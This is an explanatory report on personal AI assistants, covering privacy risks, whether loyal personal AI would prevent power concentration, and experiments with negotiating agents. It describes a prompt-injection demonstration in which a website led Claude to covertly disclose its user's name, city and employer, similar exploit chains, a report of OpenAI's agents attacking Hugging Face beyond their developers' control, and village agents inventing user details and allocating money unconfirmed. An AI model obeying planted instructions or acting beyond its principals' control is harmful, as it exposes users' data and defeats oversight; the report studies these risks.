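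Muse sent Meta employees bank balances that may have been leaked from other people's accounts. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, including reports of childcare requests and product orders that the recipients had never made. Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. Meta said that many of the messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it had dealt with the problem. Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right, and a user who receives an unfamiliar bank balance can't tell either.

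### Planted instructions

An attacker who can get the agent to send out the user's data may not need to break into the company's systems or the user's account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the three conditions that make this possible the "lethal trifecta": the agent holds private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. A personal assistant that remembers its user, reads the web and contacts other people meets all three by design.

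In July 2026 Ayush Paul demonstrated the attack on his own Claude account. He built a website that posed as a security check and asked visiting AI assistants to identify their users. Claude passed on his name, home city and employer without showing this in its visible reply. Anthropic had restricted the addresses Claude could open to prevent such theft, but Paul found a gap. The company paid him no reward, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It then closed the gap by stopping Claude's browsing tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

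That repair makes research on the web harder, because much of it involves following links. It also closes only one gap. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes a different chain of flaws, found by the security firm Oasis, that could have let an attacker search a victim's past conversations and steal information from them. Anthropic had fixed one of the three flaws and was working on the others. The problem isn't unique to Claude, since TechRadar also mentions a researcher who showed that Muse could be made to send a user's voice recordings to an outsider.

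Asking the user to approve emails and purchases, as Muse does, only partly helps. In Paul's demonstration, Claude only visited web pages, which few people would want to approve one by one.

### Courts and police

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against the company. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, although those users had nothing to do with the suit. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its obligation to keep preserving new logs ended that September. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would retain nothing.

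Police can also get a warrant for a suspect's conversations, or seize the phone or laptop he used. The law protects what people tell their lawyers, and to varying degrees what they tell doctors and priests, but it has no similar rule for what they tell an AI. In February 2026 another federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, held that legal privilege did not cover documents a fraud defendant had produced with Claude while preparing for his case, because Claude isn't a lawyer and the terms he used it under did not promise confidentiality.

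A stored profile would be more convenient for an investigator than the conversations behind it, and also more misleading. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a poisoning scene, and the assistant's memory records that she is interested in undetectable poisons. The conversation would show that she was asking for help with fiction, but an investigator couldn't see that if the company had deleted the conversation and kept the profile.

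### People the agent deals with

An agent also discloses personal information during its ordinary work. To book a hotel for a man with diabetes, it may have to ask for a fridge for his insulin, but it doesn't have to say that he is travelling to a job interview. The same distinction applies in OpenAI's example of the pregnant user, whose colleagues should hear only about her dietary restrictions.

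Current models probably get this wrong sometimes, but there is little public evidence of how often. This is partly because the user may never find out what an agent wrote to, for example, a hotel. The study of access decisions showed that personalisation can make a model's choices fit some users less well, and that users' own choices aren't always settled.

### What each remedy protects against

The table compares six remedies with these six kinds of exposure.

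| Remedy | Developer's use | Accidental publication | Breach | Planted instructions | Courts and police | People the agent deals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the user's device | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Partly | No |
| Encryption the developer can't open | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Partly | No |
| Separate memories | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Deletion | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
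| Portability | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Legal privilege | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

If an assistant runs entirely on Maureen's laptop, the company has none of her data to train on or leak, and the police have to get it from her. But the model is weaker, and she loses everything if the laptop breaks and she has no backup. A compromise is to keep the assistant's memory of her on the laptop and send only the passages relevant to each question to a large model in a data centre. *PersonaMem-v2* suggests that a short note on a user can work about as well as a long history, so sending less need not make the answers much worse. The company would still see those passages, and over a year they could add up to most of her profile.

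Encryption can keep the developer's employees from reading what a user tells an assistant, though less simply than in a messaging service. WhatsApp can deliver a message without decrypting it, but an assistant's data centre has to decrypt what the user sends so that the model can process it. Designers can confine this step to a sealed machine whose operator can't look inside. The user's device checks a cryptographic certificate showing which software the machine is running, and sends the data only if that software is the approved version. Gwern's tamper-proof machines use the same idea. The user still has to trust the hardware maker and whoever inspected the software, but not every employee of the developer.

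Both methods prevent the developer from seeing how its assistant fails or what people do with it, so it can't look for harm among its users, as Lange thinks it should. Anthropic has tried to ease a similar conflict for business customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that retains none of a customer's data but monitors automatically for misuse. A personal assistant could use such a system only if its memory were stored somewhere other than with the developer, because it needs stored data to remember its user.

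A sealed machine or a laptop would not have stopped the attack on Paul's account, because the attacker's instructions go to the agent, which must read the memory to do its job. The agent needs access to less of that memory. With separate memories, the assistant that browses for hotels would know Maureen's budget and dates, so a malicious page could steal those but nothing about her health or her quarrels. The separation would also keep any mention of her heart tablets out of the walking group's holiday plan. She would lose some useful advice, such as to avoid a hilltop hotel, unless she shared the relevant health information with the hotel assistant. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since *Beyond Similarity* tested a filter that reduced misplaced memories without weakening recall.

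Deleting information protects a user only if no copy remains. A memory can outlive the ChatGPT conversation it came from, and the 2025 court order shows that a company may have to keep what a user has deleted. A developer that has trained an adapter on one person can discard the whole adapter, but removing a single fact from it is much harder. Automatic expiry would help people who never think of deleting anything. Maureen's flight details could disappear a month after she comes home with almost no inconvenience to her, but the assistant would be worse at its job if it forgot that she is allergic to penicillin.

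People can also avoid giving an assistant sensitive facts. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword questions, for example turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. They report that over 94 per cent of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. This works well for general advice but badly when, for example, a woman wants to know what her blood-sugar result means, because the answer depends on her age, weight and symptoms.

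Portability, the right to take one's data to another service, doesn't prevent any of these leaks, and it creates another copy of the data to protect. A thief who gets into an account could even export everything in one file. But portability lets users leave a careless company without starting again with a new assistant, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Exports also let outsiders check what a company stores, and both audits of ChatGPT's memory depended on them.

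Legal privilege would make the assistant no less convenient for the user, but it would protect her only against courts and police. Sam Altman has called for something like it, arguing that people talk to ChatGPT as they would to a doctor or a lawyer. The disadvantages would fall on other people. When the landlord's agent left out the Muslim applicants, its record of why might have been Yusuf Ahmed's best evidence against the landlord, and a broad privilege would let the landlord withhold it. A narrower rule could protect conversations in which someone seeks advice about her health or legal position, but not the record of what an agent did to other people on her instructions.

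## Would a loyal AI for every person prevent the concentration of power?

Some writers argue that if everybody had a capable AI that was loyal to them, no government, company or small group could use AI to dominate everyone else. Their claim is about future systems that could do most of the work people now do, so it is harder to test than claims about memory or persuasion.

### Why the powerful need other people

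In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and large companies treat ordinary people well because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax therefore gains from good schools, and a software company will do its programmers' laundry to stop them leaving for a rival.

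Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken both reasons and compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poorer than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little reason to educate more people than it needs to run the wells. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would be in a similar position.

Oil countries don't all treat their people alike, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they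 feared revolt. Drago and Laine don't expect that fear to last, because a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could spot a revolt early and put it down without needing soldiers who might refuse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it, as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for them in one role after another. The paper distinguishes the control people exercise on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, from the influence they have because the system can't run without them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so the economy mostly produces what people want and can pay for. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI may be making a sensible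 decision, but if every firm does so, the accountants lose their income and their influence over what firms produce.

The argument for personal AI then runs as follows.

1. AI that can work, police and fight lets its owners manage without other people's labour or consent.
2. If only a few people own such AI, everyone else depends on their goodwill.
3. If everyone commands capable AI, people still have something to sell, and they can detect abuse and resist it in the market, in court and in politics.
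4. An AI that secretly serves somebody else gives its user none of this protection.
5. AI should therefore spread widely, and each person's AI should be aligned with that person.

### Proposals for spreading it

Drago and Laine summarise their programme as avert, diffuse and democratise. To avert catastrophes, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new diseases and use AI to rewrite insecure old software. They want to prevent disasters partly for the sake of doing so and partly because governments tend to seize power after them. To diffuse AI, they would first build tools that make people more productive. Later, each person would have an agent closely aligned with her that earned money for her. The state would tax her income instead of the agent's activities. To democratise institutions, they would reform campaign finance, speed up courts and legislatures, and use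 AI to track which companies had lobbied for a bill.

If a company's agent could do the same work as one woman's agent, it isn't obvious why anyone would pay for hers. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) answer with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local and never reaches a central planner. The woman may know from her neighbours that her street wants a coffee shop, while a corporation with far better AI does not. Drago and Laine say that a planner would need a microphone on every person to collect all this knowledge. But ten million people who tell a hosted assistant about their day supply a good part of it, so the argument is much stronger for an agent that keeps its user's knowledge from the company hosting it. Drago and Laine had a stake in the argument, since they planned to build AI tuned to individuals.

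Zuckerberg argues that competing interests check each other. He says that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court even when that person was in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. He doesn't think any single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things.

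His essay also raises a serious difficulty for the argument. He accepts that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. His main remedy is for Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to give self-improvement a share while people direct the significant majority. But suppose a company gave its users 90 per cent of its computers and kept 10 per cent for a system that had become a hundred times more efficient. The company would then control about 92 per cent of the effective intelligence (1,000 / 1,090), unless it passed the improvement on to its users.

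*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from 2026, deals with this problem directly (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Its author would give everyone an assistant that isn't superintelligent, improve AI by a small step, give everyone the improved version, and repeat. Each step has to be small enough that the new AI couldn't defeat all the older ones combined, so a developer who kept it back would risk a conflict that it couldn't win. If the developer has a share `s` of the world's computing power, and the new AI gets `g` times as much out of each computer, the developer can overpower everybody else when

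`g > (1 − s) / s`

It would need a nineteenfold improvement with 5 per cent of the world's computers, or a ninety-ninefold one with 1 per cent, so Zuckerberg's hundredfold improvement is enough in both cases. The formula also overstates everyone else's strength, because it assumes that they would all act together. The post's author gives this plan "maybe a 1–10% chance of working", and would much prefer that governments agree to pause AI development. Slow, even steps would need an international agreement and a way to enforce it, so the plan doesn't look any easier than a pause.

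In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues more broadly that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence. He worries that concentration could be the "default path", with power going either to a few organisations or to AI itself. He thinks the United States has done well because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints, so he objects to a benevolent AI ruler as much as to a human one. He recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s, who hoped that small, cheap computers would free people from the large machines of companies like IBM. He concedes that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, and leaves open how to spread it.

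### If institutions have AI too

One remedy Kulveit and colleagues propose for gradual disempowerment is AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) expects them to help only a little, because states and companies will have AI as well. Anyone who doubts that has to explain how individuals would get a technology that governments and the richest companies couldn't.

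Their AI will also be stronger, because they can pay for more computing. Someone who sues a big company today already faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, so a clever opponent has some chance of outwitting them. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to a corporate one with far more computing power. He adds that companies will gain more from AI than people will, because a company has to spread its thinking over thousands of employees who mishear and forget things, while a person's brain already runs that person well.

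Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for a woman's stay in hospital. She can spend $240 on an AI to argue her case. The insurer spends $240,000, because 5,000 other customers have the same clause in their policies and the outcome will affect them all. How badly this hurts her depends on how much extra thinking helps. Economists often model such contests with a formula like this one:

`p = (m × x^r) / (m × x^r + y^r)`

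Here `p` is her chance of winning, `x` is her spending and `y` is the insurer's. `m` is the strength of her case, and `r` measures how much an advantage in spending matters. With `m` = 1, the case is evenly balanced. With `m` = 4, she would win 80 per cent of the time if both sides spent the same.

| Effect of spending (`r`) | Her chance with a balanced case | Her chance with a strong case |
|---|---|---|
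| 0 (none) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 67% |
| 1/3 | 9% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Cheaper AI doesn't change these figures if it gets cheaper for both sides, because only the ratio of their spending matters. Zuckerberg's prediction of fairer courts would therefore come true only if `r` is low or spending is much more equal than this.

Drago and Laine consider the same problem in a footnote. They think extra intelligence helps enormously in races, such as high-speed trading or being first to make a discovery, and much less when the result depends on a particular piece of information. If the woman's case depends on one line in her hospital record, a $240 assistant may well find it. They know of no general argument about which situation is more common. Kulveit also says the matter isn't clear, and that his group had to cut back its experiments on it for lack of money. Early trials of agents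 haggling over prices have had mixed results. Stronger models got better deals in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), but a weaker buyer earned its owner more in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

Rules can also lower `r`. California's small claims courts generally keep lawyers out, which limits what a richer side can buy. A judge could also cap the length of filings or the number of arguments, since an AI with $240,000 to spend could otherwise file more than the woman's assistant could answer. No such rule applies to a market or a lobbying campaign.

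Kulveit's other objection is that the insurer can coordinate more easily than its customers. Its AI systems can share everything they know and follow one strategy. If each of the 5,000 customers spent $240, they would have $1.2 million between them, five times the insurer's budget. But a win would help them all, so each has a reason to let the others pay. If one in ten joined, they would have $120,000, half the insurer's budget. Personal agents could make joining easier by finding customers in the same position and drafting an agreement, which is why Kulveit wants researchers to speed up work on this kind of ability. The agents would have to reveal their users' medical disputes to find each other, though.

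He still prefers a world where people have such agents. If the insurer uses AI and the woman doesn't, she is worse off than she would be with $240 worth of help.

### Many agents, one host

Even equal agents would not disperse power if one company ran them all. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, an analyst's reply to the essay, objects that "access is not power." Millions of people use Muse, but Meta can change how every Muse behaves with a single update. If a government persuaded Meta to stop its agents from helping people organise protests, all those users would lose that help at once.

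The privacy Zuckerberg promises would make it harder to spy on the protesters, but Meta could still replace the model that advises them. He also writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is used, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models. The directors would be a check on him, but they don't answer to the users.

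Open models give users more independence from developers. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can run copies that the developer can't alter or withdraw. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta published the parameters of Muse Glimmer in August and promised to publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and that these were the largest American open models. An agent advocate, which answers only to its user, could run on one of these models.

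The protection is weaker for future models. A user can keep her copy of Muse Glimmer forever, but she depends on Meta or another company to train its successor, and that company can stop publishing its models at any time. The newest models may also stay closed. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not taken its open approach. If the insurer rents the best closed model and its customer runs an older open one, the customer again faces a version of the problem in the table.

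Running a model at home is also expensive, because the machine is idle most of the time. Suppose a suitable computer costs $3,000 and lasts four years. If its owner uses it for an hour a day, each hour costs about $2.05, before electricity. In a data centre that keeps the same machine busy for 20 hours a day, an hour costs about 10 cents. Data centres save even more by answering many people's questions at once. Owning an AI therefore costs more than using a hosted one, and most people probably won't pay extra for independence until they have a reason to distrust their host.

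Drago and Laine hope there will eventually be a powerful AI chip in every home, as there is now a computer in most pockets. Until then, they suggest using sealed machines in data centres, as Gwern does. They also want groups of smaller organisations to train models together over the internet, so that people depend less on a few companies for new models. A town or a union could share one machine among its members, which would keep it busy, but the members would have to trust whoever ran it.

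### Wide access and people who mean harm

An AI that is loyal to everyone is also loyal to people who want to hurt others. A rough estimate of the number of serious attacks a year is

`attacks = N × f × p`

where `N` is the number of people with access, `f` is the share who would attempt an attack and `p` is the chance in a year that one of them succeeds. Suppose one person in ten million would try to start a pandemic. Among eight billion people, that is 800. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be eight pandemics a year. To bring that down to one a century, defences would have to cut each attacker's chance to about 1 in 80,000.

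Zuckerberg finds the numbers far less frightening. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials more tightly, speed up the approval of new treatments and make sure defenders always have more computing power than attackers. In cybersecurity, he expects wide access to make everyone safer, because more people will find and fix flaws.

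Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how he would deal with an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg's policy is to watch for harmful cases and adjust, which works for spam but could come too late for a disease. Newton also thinks Zuckerberg has turned a question about whether anyone can control these systems into one about who owns them. Both men cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Newton takes it as evidence that developers can't reliably contain their agents, while Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used open models to repair the damage. Both can be right, since defenders can benefit from the same models that escape their developers' control.

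Zuckerberg's proposal for preventing misuse also conflicts with his case for a balance of power. He wants governments to receive new models while they are still in training, so that the police and the army can stay ahead of criminals. But this would also keep the government ahead of the citizens who are supposed to use their agents to check it.

Drago and Laine try to avoid this conflict with defences that protect everyone without giving anyone more power over other people. For example, a filter that kills germs in a school's ventilation system protects pupils without helping a government to watch them. Screening DNA orders does require someone to keep records, but only of laboratories. Drago and Laine are reacting partly to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones so that officials can stop a lone person from destroying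 the world. Barak similarly warns that governments have used real threats to take away freedoms, as the United States did when it hunted Soviet spies in the 1950s. These are good reasons to try defensive technology first, but they don't show that it would be ready before someone could misuse a widely available model.

### Where people's wishes come from

A loyal agent takes its goals from its user, so it protects her only to the extent that those goals serve her interests. Kulveit calls this the Achilles heel of most economic answers to gradual disempowerment, because they ignore how people come to want things.

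Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, an idea has needed human followers, so one that did its followers terrible harm tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, and can test thousands of versions to find the most compelling. They could therefore keep a harmful idea spreading after it had lost the human followers it once needed. If, over ten years, a town's workers come to prefer an evening with an AI companion to a union meeting, their agents may serve them faithfully and never organise a union, because nobody asks for one.

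Culture has always shaped what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and a worker who enjoys her evenings may be right to skip the meeting. But people's influence over the culture that shapes them would change. As a modest defence, Drago and Laine propose software that fetches what a person needs from a website or social network without showing her the parts designed to hold her attention. A loyal agent could do this well, provided the company running it didn't also depend on her attention.

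### Institutions that answer to citizens

Kulveit's best guess is that people will need something like a state whose aim is to strengthen its citizens. But advanced AI weakens the state's reasons to care about them. If machines do the work, redistributing the proceeds would solve poverty but worsen the imbalance of power between citizens and the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

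Norway shows that institutions can hold up under such conditions. It is still a democracy, even though its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI has a similar effect, reforms made before it replaces most workers will do much more good than reforms made afterwards.

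One of their proposals would use personal AI for this purpose. Models aligned with individual citizens could tell a legislator, in far more detail than a poll does, what people in her district think about a bill. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that a person is always in charge.

Some of those affected by powerful AI could never take part in a balance of power among personal agents. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* points out that nobody will give every factory-farmed chicken a superintelligent assistant. People who are not yet born won't have one either, and an infant's assistant would in practice answer to the parents. All of these groups need laws that protect them whether or not they can bargain.

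### Evidence and conjecture

Companies currently host most people's agents, as with Muse and Instinct. If that continues, personal AI will spread the use of AI much more widely than control over it.

The evidence on cost is more encouraging. If Kelly is right that the price of a given level of ability halves every six or seven months, then in five or six years $240 will buy what $240,000 buys today. Most people could then afford an AI with a good lawyer's skill, though the insurer could afford a much better one. However, Drago and Laine worry about a period in which an AI that can replace a skilled worker costs around $20,000 a year, which a company would pay but most individuals couldn't. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones can also be measured, and its importance depends on `r`. An agent that is a year behind may be good enough to contest a hospital bill but useless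 for trading shares.

Forecasts of how long people will have to prepare are already getting shorter. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected AI to need almost seven years before it could complete month-long software tasks 80 per cent of the time. They extended a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of task AI could complete doubled roughly every seven months. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, AI would need closer to four years.

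The central claims are still conjecture. Nobody has seen an economy that could run without human workers, so nobody knows whether its rulers would neglect everyone else. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but those states still need some workers and buy most of their goods from countries that need many more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for a third of their work, workers might keep a good deal of bargaining power even without loyal agents.

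According to Drago and Laine, one sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold would be ordinary governments starting to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, as oil states depend on oil. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country, while Norway got about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil.

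## What happens when people's personal agents deal with one another?

The woman who disputes her hospital bill faces an insurer whose AI Kulveit expects to be stronger than hers. But people would also use agents to deal with neighbours and with strangers selling second-hand bikes. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes two similar services that companies already offer. Pine AI's agent disputes bills by phone for its customers, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices. Once the business has an agent too, the two agents negotiate, each for its own principal.

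### Coase's idea

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining were cheap enough. Suppose a bar makes an extra £200 a night from live music, and the man upstairs would put up with the noise for £120. If he has a right to quiet, the bar can pay him £150 and both come out ahead. If the bar has a right to play, he would offer at most £120 to stop the music, and the bar would refuse. The music plays either way, because it is worth more to the bar than quiet is to him. But compared with a quiet night, he ends up £30 better off if he has the right to quiet and £120 worse off if the bar has the right to play.

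The bargain creates a gain of £80. If the parties would have to spend more than that to find each other, haggle and enforce the agreement, they won't make it, and the council will set one closing time for every bar in town. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier expects agents to cut them from thousands in legal fees to pennies. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

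In one of his examples, a family's agent knows that their child has asthma and asks diesel lorries for a "clean air fee" to use the street. Each lorry's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, everyone's agents drop their prices and clear the road for her. Economists discuss the same prospect in *The Coasean Singularity?*. Obadia (2026) describes a British public research programme in which agents would act as people's "faithful representatives".

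Krier accepts that somebody still has to decide whether an upstairs neighbor starts with a right to quiet. He would keep the rights that courts have settled and leave changes to democratic politics. He also admits that a poor farmer may sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash, so the bargain reflects his poverty as well as his preferences.

The agents also need information about their users, such as that a quiet night is worth £120 to this man. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and let an agent trade for them. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents put pairs of books in the same order 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Anthropic considers this good for such a short chat, and found that the market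 fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people. An assistant with months of memory might do much better, which is a good argument for personalised alignment. But it would also have more private information to reveal, and if the man's agent discloses the £120 figure, the bar will offer £121.

Bargains that need everyone's consent are harder. Suppose a developer would pay ten homeowners up to £100,000 in total for permission to put up an ugly building, and nine of them would settle for £5,000 each. The tenth can hold out for £55,000. Krier proposes that the owners' agents form a club. Each owner privately enters the least she would accept, the club makes the developer a single offer, and everyone gets the same payment if he accepts. Krier argues that an owner has no reason to exaggerate, since inflating her figure can prevent the deal but can't raise her payment. This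 is true if the club fixes the payment in advance, but if it calculates the payment from the owners' figures, the owner with the highest figure can still push it up.

Such rules also rely on agents to recognise that honesty is in their interest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. One model behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the other barely did.

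### An unequal split

Suppose two agents have found a bargain with a gain of 100 and have to divide it. In a standard model, named after the mathematician John Nash, they choose the share `x` for one side that maximises

`x^α × (100 − x)^(1 − α)`

Here `α`, between 0 and 1, is that side's bargaining weight. The formula assumes that each extra pound is worth the same to both principals and that neither gets anything if the talks fail. The maximum is where `α / x = (1 − α) / (100 − x)`, which gives `x = 100α`. Equal weights give £50 each, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give £70 and £30. Over twenty deals at 0.7 and 0.3, the principal with the weaker agent gets £600 instead of the £1,000 that equal weights would give.

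Whether she should mind depends on what she would have done without an agent. If the deals would never have happened, she is 600 better off. If she would have made 15 of them herself on equal terms, she would have had 750, so the agent has cost her 150. She breaks even if she would have made 12. Agents seem to do best when they make bargains that nobody used to make, like the lorry's fee, and worst when they replace haggling that people already did well.

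### Agents haggling in experiments

Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how much money people lose by using a weaker agent. They had nine models negotiate over real products, including cars, houses and electronics. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bought from a copy of itself, it got an average discount of 6.1 per cent. Three weaker models that bought from it got discounts of 3.0 to 5.1 per cent and paid 1 to 2 per cent more. On a $20,000 car, 2 per cent is $400. Weak sellers lost more, taking in 7 to 14 per cent less when DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer.

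The agents also made mistakes that would annoy any user. Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, agreed to prices above its user's budget 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent or less for the stronger models. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, then paid more than the list price. Others kept haggling after the seller had named a final price. Agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, so users who set a high limit to save trouble would pay more. Developers have since replaced these models, and overspending is probably rarer now. But users who run an agent on their own device for privacy, or who can't pay for a better one, are the most likely to have a weak agent.

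Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents traded without asking anyone for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

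Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

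The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This weakens one of Krier's main assurances, that users will drop agents that serve them badly, because people won't know to drop a bad agent if its deals look fair to them.

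Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a user's instructions matter. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that the person behind the agent mattered a great deal and that better models made little difference. Their participants wrote instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, and participants earned more if their agents won more of the $4,000 difference. Results varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. Traits such as gender and personality explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although nobody had told the agents about them.

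The researchers call the ability to instruct an AI to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and see it as a new source of inequality. The results may conflict because these participants had to write a strategy themselves, whereas at Anthropic, Claude interviewed people about what they wanted. If so, an assistant that already knows its user could reduce this inequality, because the user wouldn't need to be good at writing instructions.

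Agents can also bargain better than people. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. People bargaining without AI had tended to swap chips one for one, which seems fair but misses better trades. The study reports that players who handed the bargaining over entirely to an AI did better than those who used it as an adviser or coach.

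The platform where agents meet affects the outcome too. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with restaurants and building contractors, showed that agents tended to favour the first proposal they received. A company that controls the order of the proposals could steer purchases without changing anyone's agent.

### A village with 239 agents

Krier's essay helped inspire a field test in California in June 2026, at a month-long gathering of people interested in technology, science and art. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents helped participants find events and people worth meeting. The agents held 11,593 negotiations over possible introductions, which led to 147 introductions that both people accepted. In these cases, the agents typically agreed in about five seconds, while the median time from discovery to acceptance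 by both people was 20 hours.

In the test, bargaining took almost no effort, but people's time was still limited, and some found their schedules overflowing with promising conversations. Agents invented details about their users. Each agent did its best for its own user, and together they used up a shared supply of computing credits. Agents also divided $10,000 of community money among proposals according to what they believed their users wanted, and the users didn't confirm the result. The participants were unusually keen on technology, so the test is a poor guide to how a town would respond to such agents.

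A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because they show how much people care. AI has made it easy to send tailored job applications in bulk, which makes it harder for employers to find the right person. A landlord with an empty flat might likewise receive 4,000 applications instead of 40, and could no longer tell from a careful letter who really wanted to live there.

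### When an outsider pays

Agents can also make a bargain that is bad overall while serving both principals perfectly. Suppose a tenant's agent and her landlord's agent agree that she may let her flat to stag parties. Each party is worth £10 to her and £10 to the landlord, and costs the neighbour below £30 in lost sleep:

`10 + 10 − 30 = −10`

More capable or more loyal agents wouldn't prevent this, and would probably find more deals like it. Coase's remedy is to bring the neighbour into the bargain. His agent could offer £25 to call off the party, which would leave all three better off than if it went ahead. But he has to hear about it in time and have £25 to spare, and the tenant might start planning parties just to be paid to cancel them. The neighbour's protection comes mainly from the law. If he has a right to quiet, the other two must pay him at least £30 to hold the party, and they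 stand to gain only £20 from it, so it doesn't happen.

When many people share a harm, Krier expects their agents to form a coalition almost instantly and name a price. That could work against a single factory, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case where bargaining would fail. Firms that replace workers with AI also reduce spending on other firms' products, so all of them might gain by agreeing to automate less. But each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do, so the agreement collapses "even with costless negotiation".

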